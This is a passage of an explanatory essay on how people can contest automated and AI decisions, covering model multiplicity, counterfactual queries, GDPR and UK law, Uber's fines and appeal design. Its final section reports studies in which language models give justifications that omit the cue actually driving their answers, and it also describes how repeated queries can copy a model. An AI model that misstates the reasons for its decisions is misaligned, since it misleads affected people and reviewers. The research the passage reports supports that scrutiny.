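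There is more than one way to decide which models belong in the set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model $f_0$ and admits every model of a given type whose error on test data is at most $\epsilon$ higher:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) \leq \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f_0) + \epsilon \}$$

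Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to produce rival models by repeating the institution's own process for choosing a model and redrawing the arbitrary choices at random, so that every rival also reflects what the developers know about the subject. How the rivals are defined matters to Ana because whoever picks them influences how much they disagree. A marketplace that wanted agreement could train ten nearly identical models. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want institutions to draw the models at random, without looking at the person's data first.

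Suppose the marketplace does this properly, and four of the ten models would not suspend Ana. If her true features call for suspension, those four are wrong. If they don't, the other six are wrong. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40% of the models get it wrong. In general, when an institution draws its model at random and the person's data are correct:

$$\Pr(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)) \geq \min\{\Pr(\hat{d}(x) = 1),\ \Pr(\hat{d}(x) = 0)\}$$

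The probability is over random draws of the model. It does not mean that Ana has a 40% chance of being innocent, or that the model the marketplace used has a 40% chance of being wrong. Ten models is a small sample, and another ten might split differently.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies predictions of reoffending using another measure, self-consistency, which is the probability that two models drawn at random agree about a person. For Ana it is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, barely above the 0.5 probability that two coin tosses match.

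Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement like this as grounds for reversal unless the institution has a good reason to prefer its model. That seems too strong for a split of six to four, and far too strong for nine to one. Disagreement among the ten models shows only that the marketplace's answer depended partly on luck, whereas a wrong address shows that it made a mistake. Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't in itself a moral wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper about medicine that cites them, recommends sending unstable cases to a human. Human review would suit Ana's case too, and the marketplace could keep her account open in the meantime.

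### A recall letter the model never saw

Now suppose the address match is real, all ten models agree, and Ana is honest. A supplier had recalled a faulty kettle, and 12 of her 14 refunds went to customers who had bought it. The recall letter would explain most of the refunds, but the model has no input for such a letter.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. If $E$ stands for features that the model left out and $e$ for their values in this case, the evidence overrules the decision when:

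$$\mathbf{1}[\,\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid X=x) > \tau\,] \neq \mathbf{1}[\,\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid X=x, E=e) > \tau\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that of 100 sellers with Ana's score, 86 are fraudsters and 14 are honest. If 7 of the honest sellers can produce a genuine recall letter and only 1 of the fraudsters can, then having a letter lowers the probability of fraud from 0.86 to 1 in 8, or about 0.13. The marketplace was right to suspect Ana at first, but it would be wrong to keep her suspended after seeing her letter.

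The argument for considering such evidence is that a decision should rest on all the relevant information available. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that with ideal models, adding features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. They count every mistake equally, which fits a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.80, the result still holds if a wrongful suspension counts as four times as bad as a missed fraudster. Both results concern averages, so a new document can still mislead in a particular case.

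Nobody has data on how often fraudsters produce recall letters, so the marketplace can't calculate Ana's new probability. It has to find out whether the letter is genuine and judge how many refunds the letter explains. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation, with the person explaining why her evidence should change the outcome. Still, evidence like Ana's letter is the only one of the three kinds that can help an honest person whom a good model has judged correctly on accurate data.

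Huang and Grote describe a medical version of the problem, which they call a failure to generalise. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he receives a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would change if he ate meat. The likely link between a vegan diet and fatigue is a lack of iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so that link probably doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps by identifying his diet as a factor in the prediction, but he needs medical knowledge to see why the model is likely to be wrong about him.

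The lease in Ana's rewritten notice belongs in this category too. If she has just moved into a flat where the banned seller used to live, the marketplace's record of her address is accurate, but her lease gives the marketplace a reason to draw a different conclusion from that record.

### Forbidden reasons

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination out of their analysis. If ethnicity happened to predict default in a bank's data, refusing a loan partly because of the applicant's ethnicity could be epistemically correct by their definition, though objectionable on moral and legal grounds.

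Counterfactual explanations are more useful for overturning a decision. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected applicant can demand that the employer revoke its decision if she learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same. She doesn't have to show that she was the best candidate. It also shouldn't matter whether her race was the main reason, or whether some smaller change to her application would also have got her the interview.

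In other cases, a person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that better test results would have got him an interview would help him, but to overturn the decision he would also have to show that his disorder lowered his results and had little to do with the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same results might not.

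The main obstacle is getting the right counterfactual. An employer can leave out the test and offer Behm some other true counterfactual, just as a marketplace can mention only Ana's refunds. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". An applicant can't avoid it by asking for one counterfactual per forbidden feature, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white, still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, and accept her if both were. Ruling out every combination of $n$ yes-or-no features takes $2^n - 1$ counterfactuals, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

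### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A person could submit a limited number of altered versions of her data and see how the decision changes. Behm could change his test result, and Yaojun could ask about his diet. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have "what-if" access to the model for a limited set of relevant inputs.

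Ana could learn a good deal from three queries under the invented formula:

| What Ana changes | Score | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the address match | 0.63 | Disproving the match would end the suspension |
| Changes 14 refunds to 13 | 0.84 | Disputing one refund is not worth her time |
| Changes her surname | 0.86 | Her surname alone made no difference |

The last query tests whether the system used something the marketplace didn't mention, which partly solves the problem her notice left open. But the marketplace could cheat by treating test queries differently from real cases, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

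Stewart (2026) proposes a more detailed design in *Beyond Explanation*. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could submit up to 50 queries, which the institution would have to run on the version of the model that made the decision. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover characteristics such as age and sex, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. Regulators would also run unannounced tests to discourage cheating.

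Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The gap probably exaggerates the value of access because, as Stewart acknowledges, people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. A single researcher classified all the cases, which is another limitation. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access. Stewart attributes these failures to the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

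Many people wouldn't know what to test. Behm, for example, might never have connected his disorder with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their queries, as a doctor chooses which questions to ask about a headache. Case workers would probably be the most expensive part of the scheme. Stewart estimates that the testing software would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. Because no such scheme exists, he bases this on what companies spend on credit disputes and data requests.

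### What the queries give away

Querying can also reveal the model to people who want to cheat it. Ana's formula has three unknown numbers, and each query that returns an exact score gives an equation for them:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.15r + 1.3a - 1.58$$

Three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all three unknowns. A fraudster could then calculate that, with a new address, he can issue 19 refunds a month without being suspended.

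Hiding a model's scores doesn't necessarily prevent someone from copying the model. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that separate approvals from refusals with a flat boundary. If the institution reports the closest point at which the decision flips, measured by straight-line distance, that one answer reveals the whole boundary. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path shows the boundary's direction and the path's end point shows its position. If the institution instead measures closeness by adding up the changes to each feature, an attacker may need one query more than the number of features. These results assume exact answers and features that can take any value, so real systems, which often use whole numbers and categories, may be harder to copy.

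A limit of 50 queries would therefore do little to protect Ana's simple formula, but it could protect a model with hundreds of features from a single user. Groups are a bigger threat, because twenty suspended fraudsters with 50 queries each could pool 1,000. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, describes a method by Aïvodji and colleagues that used that many queries to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

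Other people's privacy is also at risk. If Ana could enter any address she liked, she could find out which of her neighbours had been banned for fraud. The marketplace could let her remove the match without letting her search for other matches. For fraud detection, Stewart would go further and let only licensed representatives run the queries. This seems a reasonable compromise for Ana if she can tell her representative what to test and doesn't have to pay.

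### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote accept that the institution has to prove its system is reliable overall, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. Stewart would shift more of the burden to the institution. Suppose Maria, 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Stewart would then presume the decision is flawed unless the employer can justify the difference. Stewart would also count missing records against the employer.

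This rule addresses a gap that Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs leave. If two applications should get the same answer and don't, one of the answers is wrong, but Maria can't tell which by logic alone. A presumption in her favour means the employer has to show that rejecting her was correct. The rule applies only to changes that shouldn't matter. When Ana removes the address match and her score falls, she has shown that the match raised her score, but she still has to prove that it is false or innocent.

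It makes sense to divide the burden according to who has the evidence. Ana has the recall letter and the lease, so she should produce them. The marketplace has her file and can train the other nine models, so it should show her the file and report how many models disagreed without waiting for her to ask. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to much of this, although the Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case.

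When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision still has to go against someone. By setting a threshold of 0.80, the marketplace committed to suspending sellers only when fraud is very likely. If four of ten equally good models put the probability of fraud in Ana's case below 0.80, the marketplace can't be confident that her case meets its standard, which is a reason to decide in her favour.

Freiesleben and colleagues' framework depends on institutions wanting to meet their own standards. They admit that many real disputes are adversarial and that they don't know who should provide the evidence or mediate in those cases. A marketplace that saves money by ignoring complaints won't reverse a decision just because a theorem shows that it should, so whether a challenge succeeds depends largely on who hears it.

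### When a language model applies an open-ended policy

These definitions suit a score that estimates a fact, such as whether a seller is a fraudster. A language model that applies a ban on "abusive conduct" may have no score or threshold, and there may be no hidden fact to estimate.

A person can still overturn a decision by showing that it relied on a wrong fact. If the file says that Ana sent a customer a threatening message, but somebody else wrote it, the decision is unsound whatever kind of system read the file. It is harder to prove that the error changed the outcome, because a language model may give different answers to the same file. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an older model, repeated its earlier decision on an identical text 97.2% of the time. A single changed answer after a correction could therefore be chance. A reviewer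 should run the model many times on both the original and corrected files and compare the results.

Language models also have an advantage over fixed formulas with neglected evidence, because they can read a document that the formula has no place for, such as a recall letter. Priest asked three AI systems to decide what remedy to give people who had complained about US financial companies. Strengthening or weakening the facts of a complaint changed the outcome at least 49 times as much as the largest difference between writing styles. This suggests that new facts can change a model's decision, but not that the model weighs each one correctly or can recognise a forged letter.

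*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes "prompt multiplicity", a close equivalent of predictive multiplicity in which differently structured instructions give a model similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The complainant's wording can also change the decision. Priest had language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles without changing the facts. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not reach the same decision on all 36 versions.

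Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of them, respectively, changed a fact in a way that could matter. But when Priest excluded the flagged versions, GPT-4o-mini's disagreements remained at 94% of their previous rate. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. An institution could run this kind of test on a contested case by giving its model ten equivalent versions of the file and reporting the decision on each.

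The 40% calculation for Ana's ten models assumes that there is one correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that terms such as "hate speech" often have several legitimate meanings, and that a language model picks one without the debate that people would normally have about it. If four of ten runs find Ana's blunt reply to a customer abusive and six don't, perhaps the policy is unclear and none of the runs has misread it.

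More information about Ana wouldn't settle that kind of dispute, and asking a model what the words ordinarily mean wouldn't settle it reliably. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation were not robust and matched people's judgements only moderately at best. Clearer rules can help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested rules for AI behaviour on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. When the researchers revised ambiguous rules, or told a panel of models how to interpret them, the models disagreed less about whether a response complied.

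But models can agree on a wrong reading of the policy. A marketplace could instruct its model to treat every blunt reply as abusive and get the same answer ten times out of ten. Ana would then need to argue about what the policy should mean with someone who has the authority to change it.

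## Appeals and human review

An appeal against an AI agent's decision can help only if it reaches someone with the power to reverse that decision. Most institutions offer some kind of appeal, but it is of little use if the deadline passes before the person sees their file, or if the reviewer isn't allowed to overrule the system.

### The stages of a challenge

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an ideal challenge into six steps. A person discovers the harm, gets an explanation, considers whether to challenge the decision, makes her argument, hears the argument for the other side, and receives a ruling.

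A time limit on appeals is fair only if it runs from the day a person receives proper notice and pauses while she waits for her file. Ana discovered her suspension as soon as she tried to log in, but a seller whose listings had quietly dropped down the search results might just think it was a slow month. Without the pause, a marketplace with a 14-day limit could make every seller who waits for the file miss the deadline by taking 15 days to send it.

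A person appealing a decision needs the file on her case because she might dispute either the facts or the rule. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for its responsible lending policy. The applicant could object that the bank has her income wrong, or that its policy is unfair. A reviewer who is only allowed to correct data can deal with the first objection but not the second.

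The institution has to answer the points raised in an appeal. If Ana sends a letter that accounts for 12 of her 14 refunds, she can't tell from the reply "We have reviewed your account and our decision stands" whether anyone opened it. The marketplace should say whether it accepts the letter as genuine and, if it does, why two refunds and a shared address are still enough to suspend her.

Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't referee disputes about themselves and shouldn't try. A human reviewer may not be independent either, especially one who works for the fraud team and shares its targets. An employee from another department who took no part in the suspension would be better, and an outside body would be better still when a person's livelihood is at stake.

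Real disputes are messier, largely because the institution controls most of the steps. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues (2026) on dozens of real challenges to AI systems. Operators may deny responsibility, play down the harm, withhold information, blame human staff or close complaint channels. They may also delay or concede a case for strategic reasons, as the Robodebt officials did when they recalculated Masterton's debt as zero. Few people can keep up such a dispute alone, so Diakopoulos sees an important role for unions and other groups that can share the burden.

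### Whether the decision applies in the meantime

Suppose a marketplace suspends Ana, who earns €100 a day selling there, and her appeal takes three weeks. Even if she wins, she has lost €2,100 and probably some regular customers. But if the marketplace let every suspended seller keep trading during an appeal, fraudsters would appeal just to gain three more weeks.

The same kind of calculation that justifies a threshold can help here. Let $p$ be the probability that a seller is a fraudster, $H$ the harm of keeping an honest seller suspended during the appeal, and $F$ the harm of letting a fraudster trade during it. Leaving the account open does less harm on average when:

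$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For Ana, $p$ is 0.86, so the right-hand side is about 6.1. The marketplace's threshold of 0.80 implies that it considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraudster. Since 4 is less than 6.1, the marketplace would keep her suspended.

The marketplace could instead let Ana trade but hold her customers' money until they confirm that their goods have arrived. If this prevented three-quarters of the harm a fraudster could do and barely affected an honest seller, the ratio on the left would rise from 4 to 16, and Ana could keep trading. If her evidence, the recall letter, lowers the probability of fraud to 1 in 8, the right-hand side falls to about 0.14, and the marketplace should reopen her account even before it finishes the review.

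### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

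These rights don't help much if every company involved claims that another one decided. For example, a lender refused a German woman, OQ, a loan because of negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose what went into the score or how much each element counted. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

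The German court hearing her case saw that this would leave a gap. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU (2023), closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It applied the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a "decision". The Court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness.
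2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's system produced the score automatically.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

A bank can't avoid this result by having an employee pass on the refusal. If the score plays the determining role, the automated decision has already happened before the application reaches the employee. This reasoning doesn't apply if the bank gives real weight to other information.

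The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company must fit one of the exceptions before it starts making automated decisions.

A more recent case from Italy shows how hard it can be even to know where to send a complaint. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied through a portal for a loan that carried the company's BancoPosta brand but came from Deutsche Bank. After the bank refused her, she complained that it had entered details of her income and existing debts in a platform that some of her colleagues could read.

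Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 on 7 October 2026. The companies' agreements described each as processing data on the other's behalf. The authority found that each was responsible for its own use of the applicant's data, so each company's privacy notice should have named the other as a recipient. According to the bank, Poste tells applicants only the final outcome. The credit analysis stays between the two companies, and the bank can use a free-text field to tell Poste why it refused an application.

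The authority didn't find that a machine had made the decision, or rule on whether the applicant received adequate reasons. But Kerry Thornhill points out in the article that if a refusal notice named only the post office, someone in a similar position who wanted to dispute the grounds would send their questions to a company that hadn't made the decision. A person needs to know both who decided and who holds the file, and these may be different companies.

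### When human involvement counts

Having people look at a system's output doesn't automatically make its decisions human. Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about this in a dispute between Uber and drivers it had removed from its platform. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end a driver's access. The argument was mostly about whether this made the decisions human (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and the drivers lost on that point in 2021. Dutch civil courts generally accept a statement that the other side doesn't dispute, but it is difficult for drivers who have never seen the team at work to dispute Uber's account of it.

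The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. It also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

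Amsterdam's parking system has a more useful kind of human check. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes how camera cars read the number plates of parked vehicles and look up whether the drivers have paid. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photos before the city issues a fine. The city added this step only after it started using the cars, when it became clear that some drivers, such as those unloading at the kerb, deserved an exemption. Drivers can also see the photos online and object.

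The inspector can make a difference because the photos contain information that a payment check doesn't use. An employee who sees only a fraud flag has no other evidence to compare it with. Diakopoulos cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), who argue that a reviewer needs access to the reasons that would justify a system's output, and the authority to act on them. Reviewers also need enough time, since someone with 30 seconds per case can do little except agree with the system.

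Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

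The UK also dropped the general prohibition. Article 22B mainly restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies can automate most other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which must let people:

- get information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest it

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its guidance on 31 March 2026.

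Under the EU's rules, if losing her account would affect Ana seriously enough, a marketplace could suspend her automatically only if one of the exceptions applied. In the UK, it could usually suspend her first and offer human review afterwards. The UK approach might make better use of reviewers' time. If the law requires a human to check every decision, a company may hire people to click "approve" thousands of times a day when they could be reviewing objections. The main weakness of the UK approach is that it protects only people who object, and even they remain subject to the decision until someone reviews it.

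Article 22C doesn't set a time limit for the review, suspend the decision in the meantime, or require an independent reviewer or a reply to each point. Ministers can add requirements like these through regulations under Article 22D, if both Houses of Parliament approve. But Article 22D also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. Depending on how strict the definition is, it could end token reviews or allow a token review to exempt a decision from the rules altogether.

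### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers. The case began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

Uber's systems monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the software could flag drivers for appearing to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, a permanent one. CNIL's *Automated decisions*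 (2026), a summary by the French regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions. Article 13 requires companies to tell people how they will use their data, and the authority found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, by the compliance firm Kaamel, cites a report by the news service MLex that the reasons Uber gave for deactivating drivers were also too thin for them to understand or challenge.

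Uber has appealed, so these findings aren't final. It disputes some of the facts and the size of the fine:

| Uber's argument | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. | This reduces the harm, but a driver who lives on each week's fares can still lose a significant amount. |
| It never automated permanent deactivations. | The authority found that it did. If Uber has records of what its reviewers looked at, it could prove its case. |
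| Only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. | That makes the fine look enormous, at about €6.5 million per driver. But the number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. |
| The policies ended years ago, and drivers now have human reviews and appeals. | The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. The fine concerns 2018 to 2022. |

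Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, although the difference may come from the reporter's paraphrase.

The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, below the GDPR's maximum of 4% for this kind of breach. The argument about whether the fine is proportionate therefore involves Uber's size as well as the number of drivers affected, because a fine too small to affect Uber's finances wouldn't deter it.

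None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A quick appeal might have helped a driver suspended for a week in 2020 more than a record fine six years later.

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, aims to give platform workers that quick appeal. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. Kaamel explains that it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give reasons and, in principle, answer a request for review within two weeks, in writing and with enough detail. The directive is stricter than the UK's Article 22C on most points that matter to someone who has just lost her income. Ana couldn't use it, though, because she sells goods rather than her labour.

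### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Ana's rewritten notice listed two ways to dispute her suspension without going to court. Under the Digital Services Act, she can complain to the marketplace (Article 20) or go to a certified outside body (Article 21), and she doesn't have to try the marketplace first.

Article 20 requires the marketplace to handle her complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, but doesn't set a number of days. If the complaint gives the marketplace sufficient grounds to conclude that she didn't break its rules, it must reverse the suspension without undue delay. It must also send her a reasoned decision and tell her about the outside bodies.

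Platforms can use AI on these complaints, but the Act bans deciding them by automated means alone, and it is debatable how much human attention that ban guarantees. If staff check only a sample of a model's decisions, no human reads the complaints outside the sample, and it is hard to see how the decisions on those are anything but automated. A platform could still argue that checking a sample is adequate supervision. Meta has moved about half of its review requests to language models, so it will need to settle this question for its European users.

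An outside body has to be independent of the platforms and expert in the rules it applies. It normally has 90 days to decide after it receives a complaint, and up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, but it can refuse to follow the decision.

The European Commission reports that users disputed about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, sided with users in more than three-quarters of its first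 1,500 or so decisions, but that share includes default decisions, which users win because the platform didn't send the material the body needed. People also choose which decisions to dispute, so none of these figures measures the error rate of moderation as a whole.

The Act doesn't require the platform to restore an account while a dispute is pending. If Ana took her suspension of 9 November straight to an outside body, she might not get an answer until February, too late to sell her kettles for Christmas.

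### When an AI system decides the dispute

A model can also adjudicate a dispute instead of making the decision that someone is disputing. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, for instance, drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and authorise.

For that sign-off to have value, as with human involvement elsewhere, the arbitrator needs the parties' documents as well as the draft, enough time to read them, and the freedom to reject the draft. The Canadian decision that Law360 discusses, which set aside an award for overreliance on AI, suggests that a court may not accept a signature alone. Parties who opted into an AI arbitrator have less reason to object than parties who chose a human one, but the association still promised them a human arbitrator's judgement on the result.

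It is hard to prove that an arbitrator properly reviewed a model's draft award, because an award she considered carefully may be identical to one she signed unread. Arbitrators could keep the model's draft and a record of their changes, but an arbitrator who agreed with every word after a full day's work would leave the same record as one who never opened the file. She could also write a short note on each disputed point before reading the draft. This would take up some of the time the tool saves, but it would show that she had formed her own view.

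If an institution has the same model review a decision using the same file, the model is likely to repeat any mistake it made. Language models asked to reconsider can also abandon correct decisions under pressure, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original was wrong. A model could still help spot strong appeals early. For example, the marketplace could let it send Ana's recall letter to the front of the queue, but let only a person reject her appeal.

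### Explanations that discourage appeals

Institutions should also explain their decisions because people who receive explanations seem to complain less. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

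ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), the press release for the study, gives the results on seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

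In one study, explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

Other experiments suggest that explanations, human review and appeals have different effects. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all three with 267 people, using an imagined loan application. Explanations improved people's opinions of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their opinions of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against social media moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*. None made the decisions seem fairer to people than they did with no appeal. Many participants used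 their appeals to question the rules or the use of automation, which an ordinary appeal can't change.

All three experiments measured impressions, and people who imagine losing a case may behave differently from people who have lost one. Still, if human oversight doesn't affect how fair a procedure seems, institutions can't use public opinion to judge whether their reviewers are any good, because people would be about as content with a symbolic review as with a serious one.

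The fall in intended appeals is harder to interpret. It would be good if explanations helped people who received sound decisions see that they had no case, because pointless appeals waste time and delay justified ones, but bad if explanations reassured people who received wrong decisions. The press release doesn't mention any version of the experiment in which the ruling was clearly mistaken, so the results can't separate these two effects.

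Reassurance seems to have played a large part, because people who learned only how the AI worked were almost as unlikely to appeal as people who learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case. A general description of a system does little to help someone judge whether it got her case right. The description might correct a false belief, such as that the court let a machine decide alone, but she couldn't learn from it that the machine misread her contract.

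Some invented numbers show why it matters who stops appealing. Suppose an institution makes 1,000 decisions against people, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers correct every wrong decision that someone appeals, and without an explanation 40% of people appeal whether or not they have a good case. A reassuring notice lowers that to 30% for everyone. An informative notice lists the facts the institution relied on, so that 60% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, but only 10% of the others:

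| | No explanation | Reassuring notice | Informative notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against correct decisions | 360 | 270 | 90 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Total appeals | 400 | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Both notices reduce the number of appeals, but the reassuring one leaves ten more people with a wrong decision. Those ten might well call the process fair, so public acceptance would again be a poor guide to legitimacy.

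Researchers could find out which effect a notice has by giving some participants a decision with a mistake in it and comparing how often each group appeals. An institution could similarly have reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If it only counted appeals, it could switch to the reassuring notice, receive fewer appeals, and mistakenly conclude that its decisions had improved.

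## Testing whether a model's stated reasons drove its decision

A notice that lists specific facts helps people catch mistakes only if those facts affected the decision. If a language model suspended Ana because of her address but cited her refunds, she and the person reviewing her appeal would probably both check her refunds instead of her address.

### Why a convincing reason can be false

A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its decision, so nothing checks the reasons against whatever produced the decision. It has also learned from so many human justifications that it can write a convincing one for almost any outcome.

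Researchers therefore distinguish how plausible an explanation sounds from how faithful it is. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an unfaithful explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that didn't. A notice that cites Ana's refunds when her address caused the decision is incomplete because it omits the address, and unsound because it cites the refunds.

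Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons can leave out what drove its answer. They planted a cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and found that models swayed by the cue justified their answers on other grounds. They also used questions about social stereotypes. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often gave a stereotyped answer and then a justification that left out the feature that led to the answer.

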